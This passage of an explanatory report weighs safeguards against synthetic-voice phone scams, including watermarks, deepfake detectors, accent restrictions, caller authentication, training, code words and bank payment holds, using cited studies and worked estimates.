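The remaining option is the handset, which has the sound in every case. The computing is feasible, since the detector for a different kind of voice mark, described below, takes under 8 milliseconds per 200 milliseconds of speech on recent phones. A harder problem is that each provider may use its own mark. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, keeps a list of approved methods, which in September 2026 included 44 watermarks for images, audio and video. A phone would need software, and perhaps secret keys, for every audio mark in common use. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI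 Governance* (2025) argues for common standards. But if everyone can download the reading software, scammers can use it to check whether they have removed the mark.

Even if nobody reads the mark during the call, it can still help investigators who have a recording, and they may need the help. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners judged recordings that mixed real sentences with ones from ElevenLabs' software. One examiner missed three of the four synthetic sentences. The other caught all four but also called seven of the 12 real sentences synthetic. A surviving mark would be much better evidence than either opinion, and police could use its message to find the provider. A 16-bit mark allows only 65,536 different messages, too few for every customer of a large service to have their own. LambdaMark carries up to 48 bits with similar robustness, which is more than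 enough.

### Marking the genuine caller

Another approach is to mark real speech, so that a missing mark raises suspicion. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, built an app that does this on ordinary phones. The caller's phone emits ultrasound and records the echoes from the moving mouth and jaw. The app turns the echoes and the speech into a faint mark, and the other person's phone checks that the mark fits the speech. A recording or a synthetic voice has no matching mouth movements.

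On clean audio the app accepted 93% of genuine speech and 1% of unmarked or mismatched speech. When the researchers paired a fake voice with echoes from another person saying the same sentence, it accepted 30% to 37%. With audio compressed by Opus, a codec common in internet calls, the app accepted 97% of genuine speech at 96 kilobits a second but only 8% at 48. With G.711, the codec of traditional phone lines, it accepted 98% of genuine speech but also 19% of speech it should have rejected. *CallShield* (2026) describes another real-time mark for authenticating callers, which kept more than 91% of its bits when echo, pink noise or a low-pass filter affected 80% of the signal.

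Both people on a call need Hao and colleagues' app, so a missing mark means nothing until most honest callers have installed it. The mark also shows only that a live person is speaking, not who that person is, so a human scammer with a real Dundee accent should pass.

### Detectors that need no mark

To build a detector, developers train a neural network on many recordings of human and synthetic speech to score how synthetic a recording seems. As with watermarks, the detector gives a warning when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

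Detectors that do well in the laboratory can fail on the phone. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) reports results for AASIST, a standard detector, trained on clean recordings. Its equal error rate was 1.7% on fakes like those in its training data, 23.7% on fakes from unfamiliar software, and 46.7% on audio from the public phone network, which is little better than guessing (50%).

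Detectors work much better when they are prepared for calls. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports equal error rates of about 0.5% on two speech codecs for a detector designed for degraded calls, though only in the laboratory. The best evidence on bank calls comes from *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), in which Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft had 80 people play legitimate and fraudulent customers on real phone calls to a call centre. The fraudsters chose their own speech software and either fed the voice directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker.

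At a threshold giving 1% false alarms, the best overall system caught 88.2% of the synthetic voices fed in directly and 76.3% of those played aloud. Training on fakes that had passed through a phone call generally helped more than switching to a much larger model. The test included ten speech engines, but a scammer could use one released later.

Call processing may also cause detectors to flag real speech as fake. *AUDDT* (2025) describes a detector that misclassified real human speech, and warns of similar problems on live phone calls. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that the common method of training detectors on imitation fakes made with neural codecs can teach them to treat any trace of compression as a sign of forgery. Heavy compression raised the error rate of that paper's baseline detector from 8.3% to 25.1% on recordings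 from outside the laboratory.

### Accents scarce in the training data

A detector trained on few speakers with a given accent may misclassify their real speech as synthetic. *FairSSD* (2024) tested this on real speech in five English accents. The detectors did best on American speakers, who dominate the usual training sets. One detector wrongly flagged South Asian women about 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women, and South Asian men about 33 points more often than Australian men. Newer detectors may do better, but data on some accents is still scarce. Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, collected 27 hours of real and fake speech from 50 Indian speakers of English because existing sets included so few of them.

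*SCDF* (2025) found that detectors' accuracy also varied with the speaker's sex, age and language, and that detectors were less likely to catch fakes of older speakers. None of these studies covers Dundee.

Detectors with these gaps would do most harm to people whose accents already make listeners suspicious. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest callers with a particular accent and 1% of all other honest callers. If a tenth of honest callers have that accent, they would receive more than half of all false alarms. An Indian call-centre worker could then lose customers because of false warnings on their screens, as well as because of the customers' own doubts.

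### What a million calls would look like

Suppose a million calls include 1,000 synthetic scams, and all the other callers are human. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary calls would flag 900 scams and 9,990 ordinary calls, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. Delgado and colleagues' results suggest that these rates are realistic, if slightly generous, for a good detector. For half the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one ordinary call in 1,100.

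A detector that checks a call repeatedly will raise more false alarms than one that checks once. Ten independent checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would flag nearly 10% of ordinary calls, although checks on the same voice won't be fully independent. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that frequent alerts cause "warning fatigue", and suggest warning people only when they seem to be falling for a scam.

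The same detector is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious, such as those where the caller asks for a transfer. If one in ten of those calls were a synthetic scam, 91% of the detector's warnings on them would be right.

Watermark detection has the opposite weakness, because it misses any scam without a readable mark. Suppose the tools behind 20% of the scams add a mark, and the mark survives the call 70% of the time. If every phone had software to read the mark, it would catch 140 of the 1,000 scams, and at one false alarm per million it would almost never flag a human. The other 860 scams would get no warning, and some people might take that as a sign that the caller was safe.

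Few phones would have detection software at first. If 30% did, and half of the people who saw a warning hung up, the watermark would stop about 2% of the scams. Some of those scammers would then switch to a tool that doesn't watermark its speech.

### Lawful AI callers

The example so far leaves out legitimate calls that use synthetic voices, such as a pharmacy's automated reminders. Suppose 50,000 of the million calls are of this kind, and 60% of those use tools that add a watermark. These figures are invented, but businesses seem more likely than scammers to use commercial tools that add watermarks.

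| Method | Lawful AI calls | Scams flagged | Other calls flagged | Share of flags that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Detector | 50,000 | 900 | 54,490 | 1.6% |
| Watermark | None | 140 | About 1 | 99% |
| Watermark | 50,000 | 140 | About 21,000 | 0.7% |

A detected watermark still almost always means the voice is synthetic, but it is no longer strong evidence of fraud. Accent conversion adds to the problem, because if a provider marks converted speech, the mark will also appear on calls from honest agents who use the software to sound local.

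A watermark is stronger evidence of fraud when the caller claims to be a particular person. If a caller claiming to be a daughter in distress has a watermarked voice, the call is very probably a fraud, unless the daughter is one of the few people who speak through a voice clone because of illness. A watermarked voice from "the bank" is weak evidence if the bank uses automated calls, but it is a good reason to hang up if the caller claims to be a named employee at a local branch. A warning that said "this voice is synthetic" would leave the listener to work out whether the call is a fraud, but a warning that said "this is a scam" would usually be false.

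In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on automated calls, so callers generally need prior consent from the person they call. The ruling makes many unsolicited AI sales calls illegal, but it doesn't provide a way for phones to detect which calls had consent.

### Marking duties in Europe and the United States

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't name a method or set a minimum detection rate, so it doesn't specify whether a mark must survive a phone call.

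The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that date. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July, gave providers of older systems until 2 December, which has just passed. Businesses that use AI must also label content that looks authentic but isn't, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, but scammers are unlikely to comply.

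The marking duty helps machines identify AI content more than it helps the people who receive it. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a provider can fully obey the law while the person who sees a marked image learns nothing. The problem is worse on phone calls, since the listener usually has no file to check. Even a visible label may do little. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's study, a label vouching for a clip's origin had no overall effect on how well listeners spotted synthetic speech.

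In the United States, California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to the European duty. It requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems generate, and to offer a free public tool for checking whether their system made a file. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from January to 2 August 2026. A family with a recording of a scam call could use such a tool afterwards, if they guessed the right provider and the mark had survived. A scammer could also use it before calling, to check whether the mark was still detectable.

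## Restricting the accents a voice service offers

Consent checks and watermarks do little about the Dundee bank call, because the scammer's stock voice doesn't imitate a particular person and the listener's phone probably can't detect a watermark. A provider could go further and refuse to offer a Dundee accent at all.

The large providers don't seem to restrict accents. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and ElevenLabs control cloning through consent, customer approval or rules about purpose, but not by accent. A smaller company may have its own rule, or a large one may leave out certain voices without saying so. But companies have a commercial incentive to offer more voices. ElevenLabs advertises a library of more than 10,000, according to InternetUA's *ШІ навчився точно відтворювати місцеві акценти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

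A provider that wanted to restrict voices could do it in several ways.

| Restriction | What a scammer could do instead | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold some regional voices | Pick another voice on the same service | Anyone who wants speech in that accent |
| Require proof of identity for those voices | Use a stolen identity, or pick another voice | People without documents |
| Sell accent conversion only to vetted businesses | Hire callers who already have the accent | Freelancers and small call centres |
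| Refuse impersonation scripts and unapproved mass calling, whatever the accent | Reword the script or change tools | Banks and trainers who write mock scams |

### Why withhold a local accent

Kirk's Scottish listeners leaned towards answering "human" mainly when the recording was Dundonian, so a synthetic local voice may arouse less suspicion than a standard one. Scammers could use one Dundee voice to call every phone number in the city. In Quinn's *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, Kirk argues that they could use local voices on a much larger scale than clones of relatives, and with less effort.

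Some fraud gangs already learn to sound local without software. Investigators in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh say that callers from other states are learning its dialects, accents and slang (Kumar, 2026, *Local dialects become new weapon in cyber fraud*). Officials cited in *Cyber Fraudsters Use Local Dialects To Trap Victims* (Siddiqui, 2026) say that callers sound local when the story is an electricity bill, a request to update bank details or a job offer. They use formal, authoritative language in "digital arrest" scams, which rely on intimidation.

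This resembles the split in accent ratings, where listeners judge local speakers as warmer and standard speakers as more competent. Gangs that train callers in a dialect presumably expect it to help, but they could be wrong, and callers who learn a dialect may also be better prepared in other ways.

The argument for limiting accent conversion is that a foreign accent makes some people hang up. Two people in the Arizona experiment gave the caller's Indian accent as a reason for doubt. A reader commenting on Jacobs's article *Real-time AI voice technology alters accents in Indian call centers* complained that their elderly parents would no longer hear the Indian accent they had learned to watch for when callers claimed to be from Microsoft. That habit may have protected the parents from some scammers, but it would also lead them to hang up on honest Indian staff.

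### Why it might not help

A provider that restricted accents would be withholding voices to prevent a loss that nobody has measured. No field test shows that a local accent gets more money out of people, and too few people fell for the Arizona calls to show whether accent matters. Kirk's listeners only labelled short phrases, and he told Quinn that he may have found something scammers haven't used yet.

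The easiest alternative for a scammer who can't get a Dundee voice is to use a standard voice from the same service to read the same script. An open-weight model is another option, although it may not speak Dundonian well. Gangs can also use human callers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that scam compounds in Burma and Cambodia sought recruits with American accents, told them they would work in a call centre and then forced them to make scam calls. ThePrint's *Armed with scripts, fine-tuned accents, Gurugram ‘call centre’ agents duped elderly* reports that Indian investigators who raided an office in Gurugram found rows of people on the phone in different accents. Human callers usually cost more than software, so a restriction could still reduce the number of calls.

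Withholding a dialect could also help scammers by preserving the belief that machines don't speak it. If Kirk is right that people in Dundee don't expect machines to speak like them, they will keep thinking so as long as lawful services don't use the dialect. Suppose that 80% of synthetic Dundee voices pass for human when lawful services avoid the dialect, and 60% when they use it widely. Without a restriction, 60 of every 100 scam calls in a synthetic Dundee voice would then pass. A restriction would have to cut those calls by more than a quarter to lower that number. If it cut them by only a tenth, 72 would pass. Scammers have many alternatives, so a small cut seems more likely.

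### What poor accent coverage does already

Withholding an accent would take usable voices away from the people who speak with it, and many of them already have little choice. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested Speechify and ElevenLabs, using voices from around May 2024. Both services then offered English in five accents, labelled African, American, Australian, British and Indian. ElevenLabs' "African" voices were all Nigerian.

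The researchers generated 58 stock voices and recruited 250 listeners. Each listener heard only voices labelled with their own accent, without knowing this, and chose which of the five accents best matched each voice. The table gives the share who agreed with the company's label.

| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
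| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most people who disagreed with the accent label thought the voice was American or British. Ratings of how natural and clear the voices were didn't differ reliably by accent, but when people rated an "Indian" ElevenLabs voice highly, they were usually rating one that sounded American or British. The researchers used at most six voices per accent from each company, so a few bad voices could account for some of the gaps. ElevenLabs' catalogue has also grown a lot since.

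The mislabelling makes a restriction harder to apply, because the provider has to know which voices have the accent. If ElevenLabs had withheld every voice it labelled "Indian" in 2024, it would have removed mostly voices that Indian listeners didn't recognise as Indian. Restricting Dundee accents would require much finer labels than "British", and someone from Dundee to check them.

Clones kept accents better. Another 250 people compared recordings with clones and rated the accent match at 69% for Speechify and 78.5% for ElevenLabs, and the ratings varied little between accents. The researchers interviewed 26 people after cloning their voices. Eight felt that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five felt that it had given them the wrong one.

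Some interviewees described having no suitable voice. One Indian participant avoided the only Indian voice on offer because it sometimes felt like mockery. Another participant said most people in their country struggled to understand the accents available. Not understanding the voice is the more serious harm, since a spoken service is little use to someone who can't follow it. If a restriction also covered voice clones, someone from Dundee who was losing their voice to illness couldn't keep a copy that sounded like them.

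### Accent conversion in call centres

Accent conversion raises a different question because the software hides the speaker's own accent. Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, introduced software from the start-up Sanas for its Indian staff in 2025, after investing $13 million in Sanas. According to Jacobs, the software transcribes the agent's words and synthesises them in the target accent, changing stress and intonation as well as pronunciation. At the time, it handled Indian and Filipino accents, and Sanas was working on versions for Latin America.

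Fisher (2025) adds in *Can You Understand Me Now*, a sponsored post about Sanas, that the program runs on the agent's device and acts as a virtual microphone, so the call-centre system receives the converted voice as if the agent had spoken that way.

Thomas Mackenbrock, Teleperformance's deputy chief executive, said that the software has "zero latency", makes customers more satisfied and shortens calls. The first claim can't be literally true, since the software has to receive a sound before changing it. The other two are plausible, but Teleperformance has invested in the product. Fisher advises buyers to track satisfaction and call length. Buyers would learn little from this unless they also switched the software off for a random half of calls and compared the two groups.

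Sanas presents the product as protection for workers. Its founders say they got the idea from a friend in a Nicaraguan call centre who solved customers' problems but heard constant complaints about his accent. Fisher points out that many call centres otherwise train agents to change how they speak, which is slow and costly and means giving up part of their identity.

Critics object that the software accommodates the prejudice instead of reducing it. An article in The Conversation argues that no accent is neutral, so "neutralising" one means replacing it with the accent of a more powerful group. It also cites Donald Rubin's finding that listeners can hear an accent merely because they associate the voice with a face of a supposedly different origin, so hiding an accent may not end the discrimination. The article instead recommends training listeners, which researchers have shown is possible.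 A project abstract from UCLA describes the converted voices as "white and American" and raises the concern that automated assimilation will become the default response to customers' bias.

The objection is strongest when an employer imposes the software. Shawn Zhang, a co-founder of Sanas, says that companies should ask agents whether they like it, but an agent may not feel free to say no. Some people would choose accent conversion. A few of Michel and colleagues' interviewees thought of using a clone for professional presentations, and they called their accent-diluted Speechify clones aspirational. A ban would take away their choice too.

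### Accent conversion in fraud

FrankonFraud's *AI Masking Tool Could Hide Impersonation Scams* opens with the story of Ryan Thompson, who loses $3,000 to a caller in India with an AI-generated American accent. The story appears to be an invented illustration, since the article cites no police report or court case and uses only "could" in its headline. The writer also describes getting a call from a supposed tax agent who had a heavy accent, with what sounded like dishwashing in the background. Sanas removes background noise too, so it could hide both the accent and the dishwashing.

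The documented use is in job fraud. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that North Korean workers applying for remote IT jobs under false identities used voice-changing software in interviews to mask their accents and pass as Western candidates. Microsoft's earlier account of the same group, *Jasper Sleet* (2025), also mentions their use of such software. An accent probably matters more in an interview than in a bank scam, because it can contradict the identity on the application and the interviewer has plenty of time to notice.

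A gang that has its own engineer doesn't depend on what a provider sells. In a case that didn't involve accents, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people in September 2026 over a romance scam that allegedly took at least NT$900 million ($28 million) from more than 20,000 victims, according to Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026). An engineer developed AI voice-changing software that let members of the gang sound like particular women on the phone.

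There seem to be no public police or court cases of phone fraud involving accent conversion. Such fraud may still happen, since a victim who hears a convincing American accent has no reason to mention software in a complaint. For now, a provider that restricted accent conversion to prevent it would be acting on a plausible risk rather than a known pattern of crime.

### Discrimination law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to businesses that provide services. Its protected characteristics don't include accent, but they do include race, which covers nationality and ethnic or national origins. In *BBC Scotland v Souster*, a case under an earlier law, a Scottish court accepted that English and Scottish people can have different national origins.

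A rule that withheld Dundee voices would apply equally to every customer. It could still be indirect discrimination if it put Scottish customers at a particular disadvantage and the provider couldn't show that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but proportionality would be hard to show without evidence that the accent increases losses. The disadvantage would be clearest if the rule covered clones, because Dundonians couldn't clone their own voices while Londoners could. Extra identity checks triggered by the customer's own accent would also risk discrimination.

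American law applies less directly to the question. Federal regulators treat some accent discrimination at work as national-origin discrimination, which could matter to a call centre that required only its Indian staff to use an accent converter. The federal ban on discrimination in public accommodations covers places such as hotels and restaurants, so it may not apply to a catalogue of synthetic voices, and state laws vary.

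### Accent or use

The safeguard formula, a × b × (1 − s), gives a rough comparison of withholding local accents and refusing impersonation scripts. UK Finance recorded £92.4 million in losses to impersonation of banks, police and other organisations in 2025. Suppose that a tenth of this involved synthetic voices, that a quarter of those voices had a local accent a provider could withhold, and that half of the synthetic calls went through services that enforce the rules.

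A scammer who can't get a local accent can use the same script with a standard one. If the local accent had raised income by a fifth, which is at the high end of what accent research suggests, the scammer would keep 83% of the money (1 / 1.2). A scammer whose script the provider refuses has to reword it or find another tool. Suppose the filter catches 60% of scripts on the services that use one, and scammers recover 70% of the lost income.

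| | Withhold local accents | Refuse impersonation scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the rule applies to | £2.3 million | £9.2 million |
| Share stopped (b) | 50% | 30% |
| Share scammers recover (s) | 83% | 70% |
| Saving | £190,000 | £830,000 |

Only the £92.4 million comes from records; the other figures are assumptions. On those assumptions, the rule about scripts saves more than restricting accents unless scammers recover over 93% of what it stops. The script rule applies to four times as much money and leaves honest customers free to use a Dundee voice.

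Withholding accents could increase losses, because people in investment games trusted standard accents more. If a local accent had cut a scammer's takings by a fifth, switching to a standard accent would raise them by a quarter, and the rule would add about £290,000 to losses.

A ban on accent conversion could cut fraud losses by at most h, the share of would-be victims whom a foreign accent puts off. If h is 5% and scammers keep calling, even a perfectly enforced ban would cut their takings by only 5%.

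US regulators have already restricted a voice technology by its use. Soundboard software lets a call-centre agent respond with recorded clips, so the listener never hears the agent's own voice or accent. In 2016, FTC staff decided to treat soundboard calls as robocalls, reversing their 2009 position. An appeals court dismissed the industry's challenge, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC’s 2016 staff letter on soundboard technology* (2018). The policy applies whatever accent the clips have, but the FTC has had to enforce it. It accused one soundboard user, Yodel, of starting more than 1.4 billion calls. A proposed order would ban the company from telemarketing and impose a $1 million penalty, part of which the FTC would suspend once the company and its co-defendant had paid $400,000.

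Enforcement depends on what each company can see. A text-to-speech provider receives the script, so it can notice a new customer generating thousands of messages from "your bank's fraud team". A dialling-software company can count calls. Internal data in 404 Media's *'AI Call Center Software' Is Powering a Scam Call Center* showed a scam operation running on Voiso, a legitimate call-centre product, though it is unclear whether the scammers used its AI features. FrankonFraud's *Scammers Exploit AI Call Center Software To Scale Up* reports over 80,000 calls in one of the operation's campaigns. A limit on calls by new customers might have exposed that sooner. Accent converters are harder to police this way. If the software runs on the agent's own device, as Sanas's does, the provider may never see the words, so it would have to rely on vetting customers before selling to them.

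Scammers can get round these rules too. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, describes little-known companies that build ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software designed to help scammers evade the platforms' restrictions. A similar reseller could buy synthetic speech under its own name and pass it on to scammers. An identity check would then identify only the reseller, but a filter would still check the scammers' scripts.

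## Warnings, caller identification and payment checks compared with provider safeguards

Unlike a provider's rules, safeguards that act on the listener, the phone network or the bank don't depend on how the scammer produced the voice. For example, a bank that holds an unusual transfer for a day gives a customer in Dundee some protection whether the caller used a cloned voice, a stock synthetic voice or their own Dundee accent.

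### Telling people what AI voices can do

In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in MINDSET*, Kirk tested whether a short message changes how people label voices, in two experiments with 150 Scottish listeners each. In the first, people who read that AI can produce authentic Scottish accents and dialects answered "human" significantly less often. In the second, a warning about the risks of AI deception had a measurable effect only when combined with the message about what AI can do.

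The results support Kirk's explanation that listeners lean towards "human" because they don't expect machines to speak like them. If listeners had simply been inattentive, the general warning should have helped too. However, people who have just read that AI can speak Scots may answer "AI" because they guess that the test contains many such voices.

The second experiment also can't show whether the general warning adds anything to the message about AI's abilities. The study's published materials list only the warning and the combined message for that experiment, so no group read the message about AI's abilities alone. With at most 75 people per message, a small effect of the warning could have gone unnoticed.

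Abertay University reports that the messages made listeners warier but no better at telling the voices apart. Real callers with Dundee accents would therefore meet more doubt too. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because Kirk measured it only in the task that followed the message. It is also unknown whether the message changes payments. The message is still inexpensive and true, and it corrects the belief that withholding Dundee voices would preserve. It would also inform many people, since Abertay cites a Starling Bank survey in which nearly 46% of UK adults didn't know that voice-cloning scams exist.

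### How quickly training fades

The best-known field test of training against scam calls had only 48 participants. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which callers told researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands that their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Before the calls, some departments received a leaflet about phone scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

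In the untrained group, 12 of 26 people complied (46%), compared with one of the 11 who had received the leaflet a week earlier (9%) and six of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier (55%). These results suggest a benefit that disappears within two weeks, although an exact test, which suits groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the gap between the one-week group and each of the others. The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't remember the campaign as untrained, which made the campaign look better than it was if forgetful people are easier to fool.

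CREST's *Psychological manipulation* summarises the same research and a related test in which strangers asked staff for their office keys. Training cut the share who handed over their keys from 59% to 37%, but this effect also disappeared after a longer delay.

Training people on the exact trick a caller will use doesn't guarantee that they will resist it either. In *Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls*, Hashmi, George and colleagues (2023) taught one group of students in Lahore how scammers exploit authority and gave another a general talk about scam calls. Eight days later, a caller claiming to work for the university said it had lost their fee records and asked for their father's name. Of those who picked up, 10 of 21 in the first group gave the name, against 16 of 29 in the second. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 356 people to detect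 a small difference, and without an untrained group they couldn't tell whether either kind of training helped. About half of the people who had recently heard a recording of a similar scam complied with this one, though giving away a father's name is much less serious than giving away savings.

A larger study found a longer-lasting benefit, but it tested whether people could recognise scams in on-screen mock-ups. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute game about scammers' tactics, to watch awareness videos and read safety tips, or to play an unrelated game. The scam game made people better at recognising scams, and the improvement lasted 21 days. Players also became more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but that faded. The study was designed to follow up only the two trained groups at 21 days, so part of the lasting gain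 could come from having taken the test before.

If benefits fade, repetition should help. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes an organisation with more than 1,300 employees that sent them fake phishing emails for a year and gave immediate feedback to anyone who fell for one. Susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. Everyone took part, so there was no comparison group, and people have more time to consider an email than a phone call. An employer could run the same programme with phone calls. A bank would find it harder, because its customers haven't agreed to receive fake scams.

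### Warnings while the phone rings or the caller talks

People don't have to remember a warning that arrives with the call. In *I used to live in Florida* (Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), 27 people installed an app that imitated incoming calls for two weeks. Participants answered 24% of calls with no label, 13% of those marked "Potential Spam" and 9% of those marked "Spam". The "Potential Spam" label was wrong half the time, and the app told participants so afterwards, but there was no sign that these false alarms affected whether they answered.

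Calls marked "Verified Caller ID" had the highest answer rate, at 40%. A label that makes people trust honest callers would also help any scammer who got it. Some interviewees were also willing to answer a call marked as spam if the screen showed a saved contact, so a scammer who fakes a daughter's number could get past the warning.

Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings in real cold calls. They called 72 people, half of them legally blind, with a scam about interest rates or Social Security numbers, and asked for consent only afterwards. Some people heard no warning, some heard a short one, and some heard a longer one that described the scam. Only two people pressed 1 as the scam demanded, both after hearing the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the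 scammer's time.

The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. None of the people who heard no warning complied, so the study could not show that warnings reduced compliance. If the three conditions were equal in size, 24 people heard no warning, and we would expect about one of them to fall for the scam at the 3.7% rate of the Arizona calls.

Newer systems monitor the conversation itself. Sharevski and colleagues describe a feature that Google previewed in 2024, in which software on the phone looks for scam patterns and displays messages such as "Banks will never ask you to move your money to keep it safe". That message would fit the Dundee call, whatever the caller's accent. Participants in their study worried about a lack of control and transparency in software that listens to calls.

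Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, tested scam warnings on 98 people in South Korea. Participants listened to a caller who might be a real prosecutor or a scammer. One group got no warning, another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got running predictions of what a scammer would say next. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 with no warning, 6.00 with the single alert and 6.27 with the predictions. The single alert is much simpler to build than the predictions and achieved most of the same gain. Participants knew that the call might be a scam and had no money at stake.

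The researchers' best model classified 98% of test conversations correctly and wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine ones. At that rate, a million calls that included 1,000 scams would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The number might be lower in practice, since the genuine conversations in the test all involved police officers issuing a summons, which sounds more like a scam than most calls do. A scammer can also persuade a victim to ignore a warning, for example by producing fake court documents.

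### What a trusted number proves

Scammers can easily make a phone display a false number, including one the victim trusts. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make this harder. As the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains, the company that puts the call onto the network attaches a signed record of the caller's number and a grade. The grade is A if the company knows its customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, B if it knows only the customer, and C if it knows neither. The company at the other end checks the signature with a public key and can use the result to label or block the call.

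Phone companies have been installing the STIR/SHAKEN call-signing system for roughly five years, according to FCC commissioner Trusty (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026). The system's governing body, STI-GA (2026), counts more than 1,900 participating companies. Coverage is patchy, partly because the system works only on internet-protocol networks and older equipment strips the signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls reached its customers signed, and 33.8% arrived with an A rating. TNS (2026), a company that analyses call traffic, puts the signed share at about 85% for calls between the seven largest carriers and about 20% for the rest.

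A good grade is only modest evidence that a caller is honest. In the TransNexus data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 3.2% of all calls. The ten companies that signed the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A. TransNexus and TNS both sell tools that go beyond authentication, so they have a reason to stress its gaps, but the FCC takes a similar view and has proposed stricter rules for awarding grades. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers.

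The FCC noted in 2025 that authentication can show whether a number is fake but often not who is calling, and proposed that phones also display a verified name. A scammer who rents a Dundee number could correctly receive an A grade for it. Authentication should therefore help most against calls that fake a number the victim already knows, such as a daughter's or the one printed on a bank card. Britain decided in 2024 not to adopt a similar system for the time being, although its networks block many calls from abroad that display British numbers.

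### Code words and calling back

Families can check a caller without a phone company's help, for example by agreeing on a code word in advance. The word replaces some of the evidence lost to voice cloning. The mother in the earlier example knows that half of all scammers can clone a voice, so she puts the chance that she is really hearing her daughter at 17%. If her daughter would remember the word 80% of the time and a scammer would guess it 1% of the time, the right word raises the chance to 94%, and a wrong or missing one lowers it to 4%. Since a frightened daughter may forget the word, a wrong answer is a reason to check further.

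The CEO Magazine suggests asking about a shared memory, such as the year of a family cruise, instead of using a code word. A memory is easier to remember, but a scammer may find the answer on social media. The magazine also recommends video calls, which offer less protection now that software can fake a face live. It gives no evidence that these checks work, and nobody seems to have measured how many families have a code word or use it under pressure.

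Calling back on a known number is probably the stronger check. Faking a caller ID changes what the screen shows but doesn't redirect calls made to that number, so a mother who dials her daughter's number will normally reach her. In the California kidnapping scam, calling the daughter earlier might have saved the $5,400. If the daughter doesn't pick up, the check fails, and the scammer's story could become more frightening.

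Calling back is a useful check only if the number doesn't come from the caller. In the Lahore experiment, 26 students gave the caller their father's name. The caller then asked them to ring a number to complete the "verification", and 18 did. They may well have felt they were being careful. Bank customers can instead use the number on the back of their card, and customers of most large British banks can dial 159 to reach their bank.

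### Holding the payment

Banks can check a payment whether or not the customer suspects anything. They can ask what the payment is for, show whether the name matches the account, or hold the money while staff look into it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment by up to an additional 72 hours. Questions and name checks are weaker than delays, because a scammer on the line can tell the victim what to answer. A delay gives the victim time to hang up and ring the bank or a relative.

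The evidence for these checks is mostly indirect. Warnings during payment may have contributed to the recent fall in British impersonation losses, but so may public campaigns or changes in what scammers do. A bank could measure the effect by randomly varying how long it holds borderline payments and comparing how many customers cancel.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how many honest payments it delays. Suppose that 100 in every million transfers come from people following a scammer's instructions, and that a bank holds 80% of those and 2% of honest transfers. It would delay about 20,000 honest payments to catch 80 scams. If half of the 80 victims cancelled, and each would otherwise have lost £9,200, the British average for police or bank impersonation, the hold would save £368,000. That is about £18 for each honest payment delayed, or £9 if scammers made up half the money through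 other scams. Most people would accept less than that to wait a day before paying a builder, but someone completing a house purchase would not.

Only the £9,200 figure comes from records. The 2% figure matters most, because a bank that halved it would double the saving per honest payment delayed.

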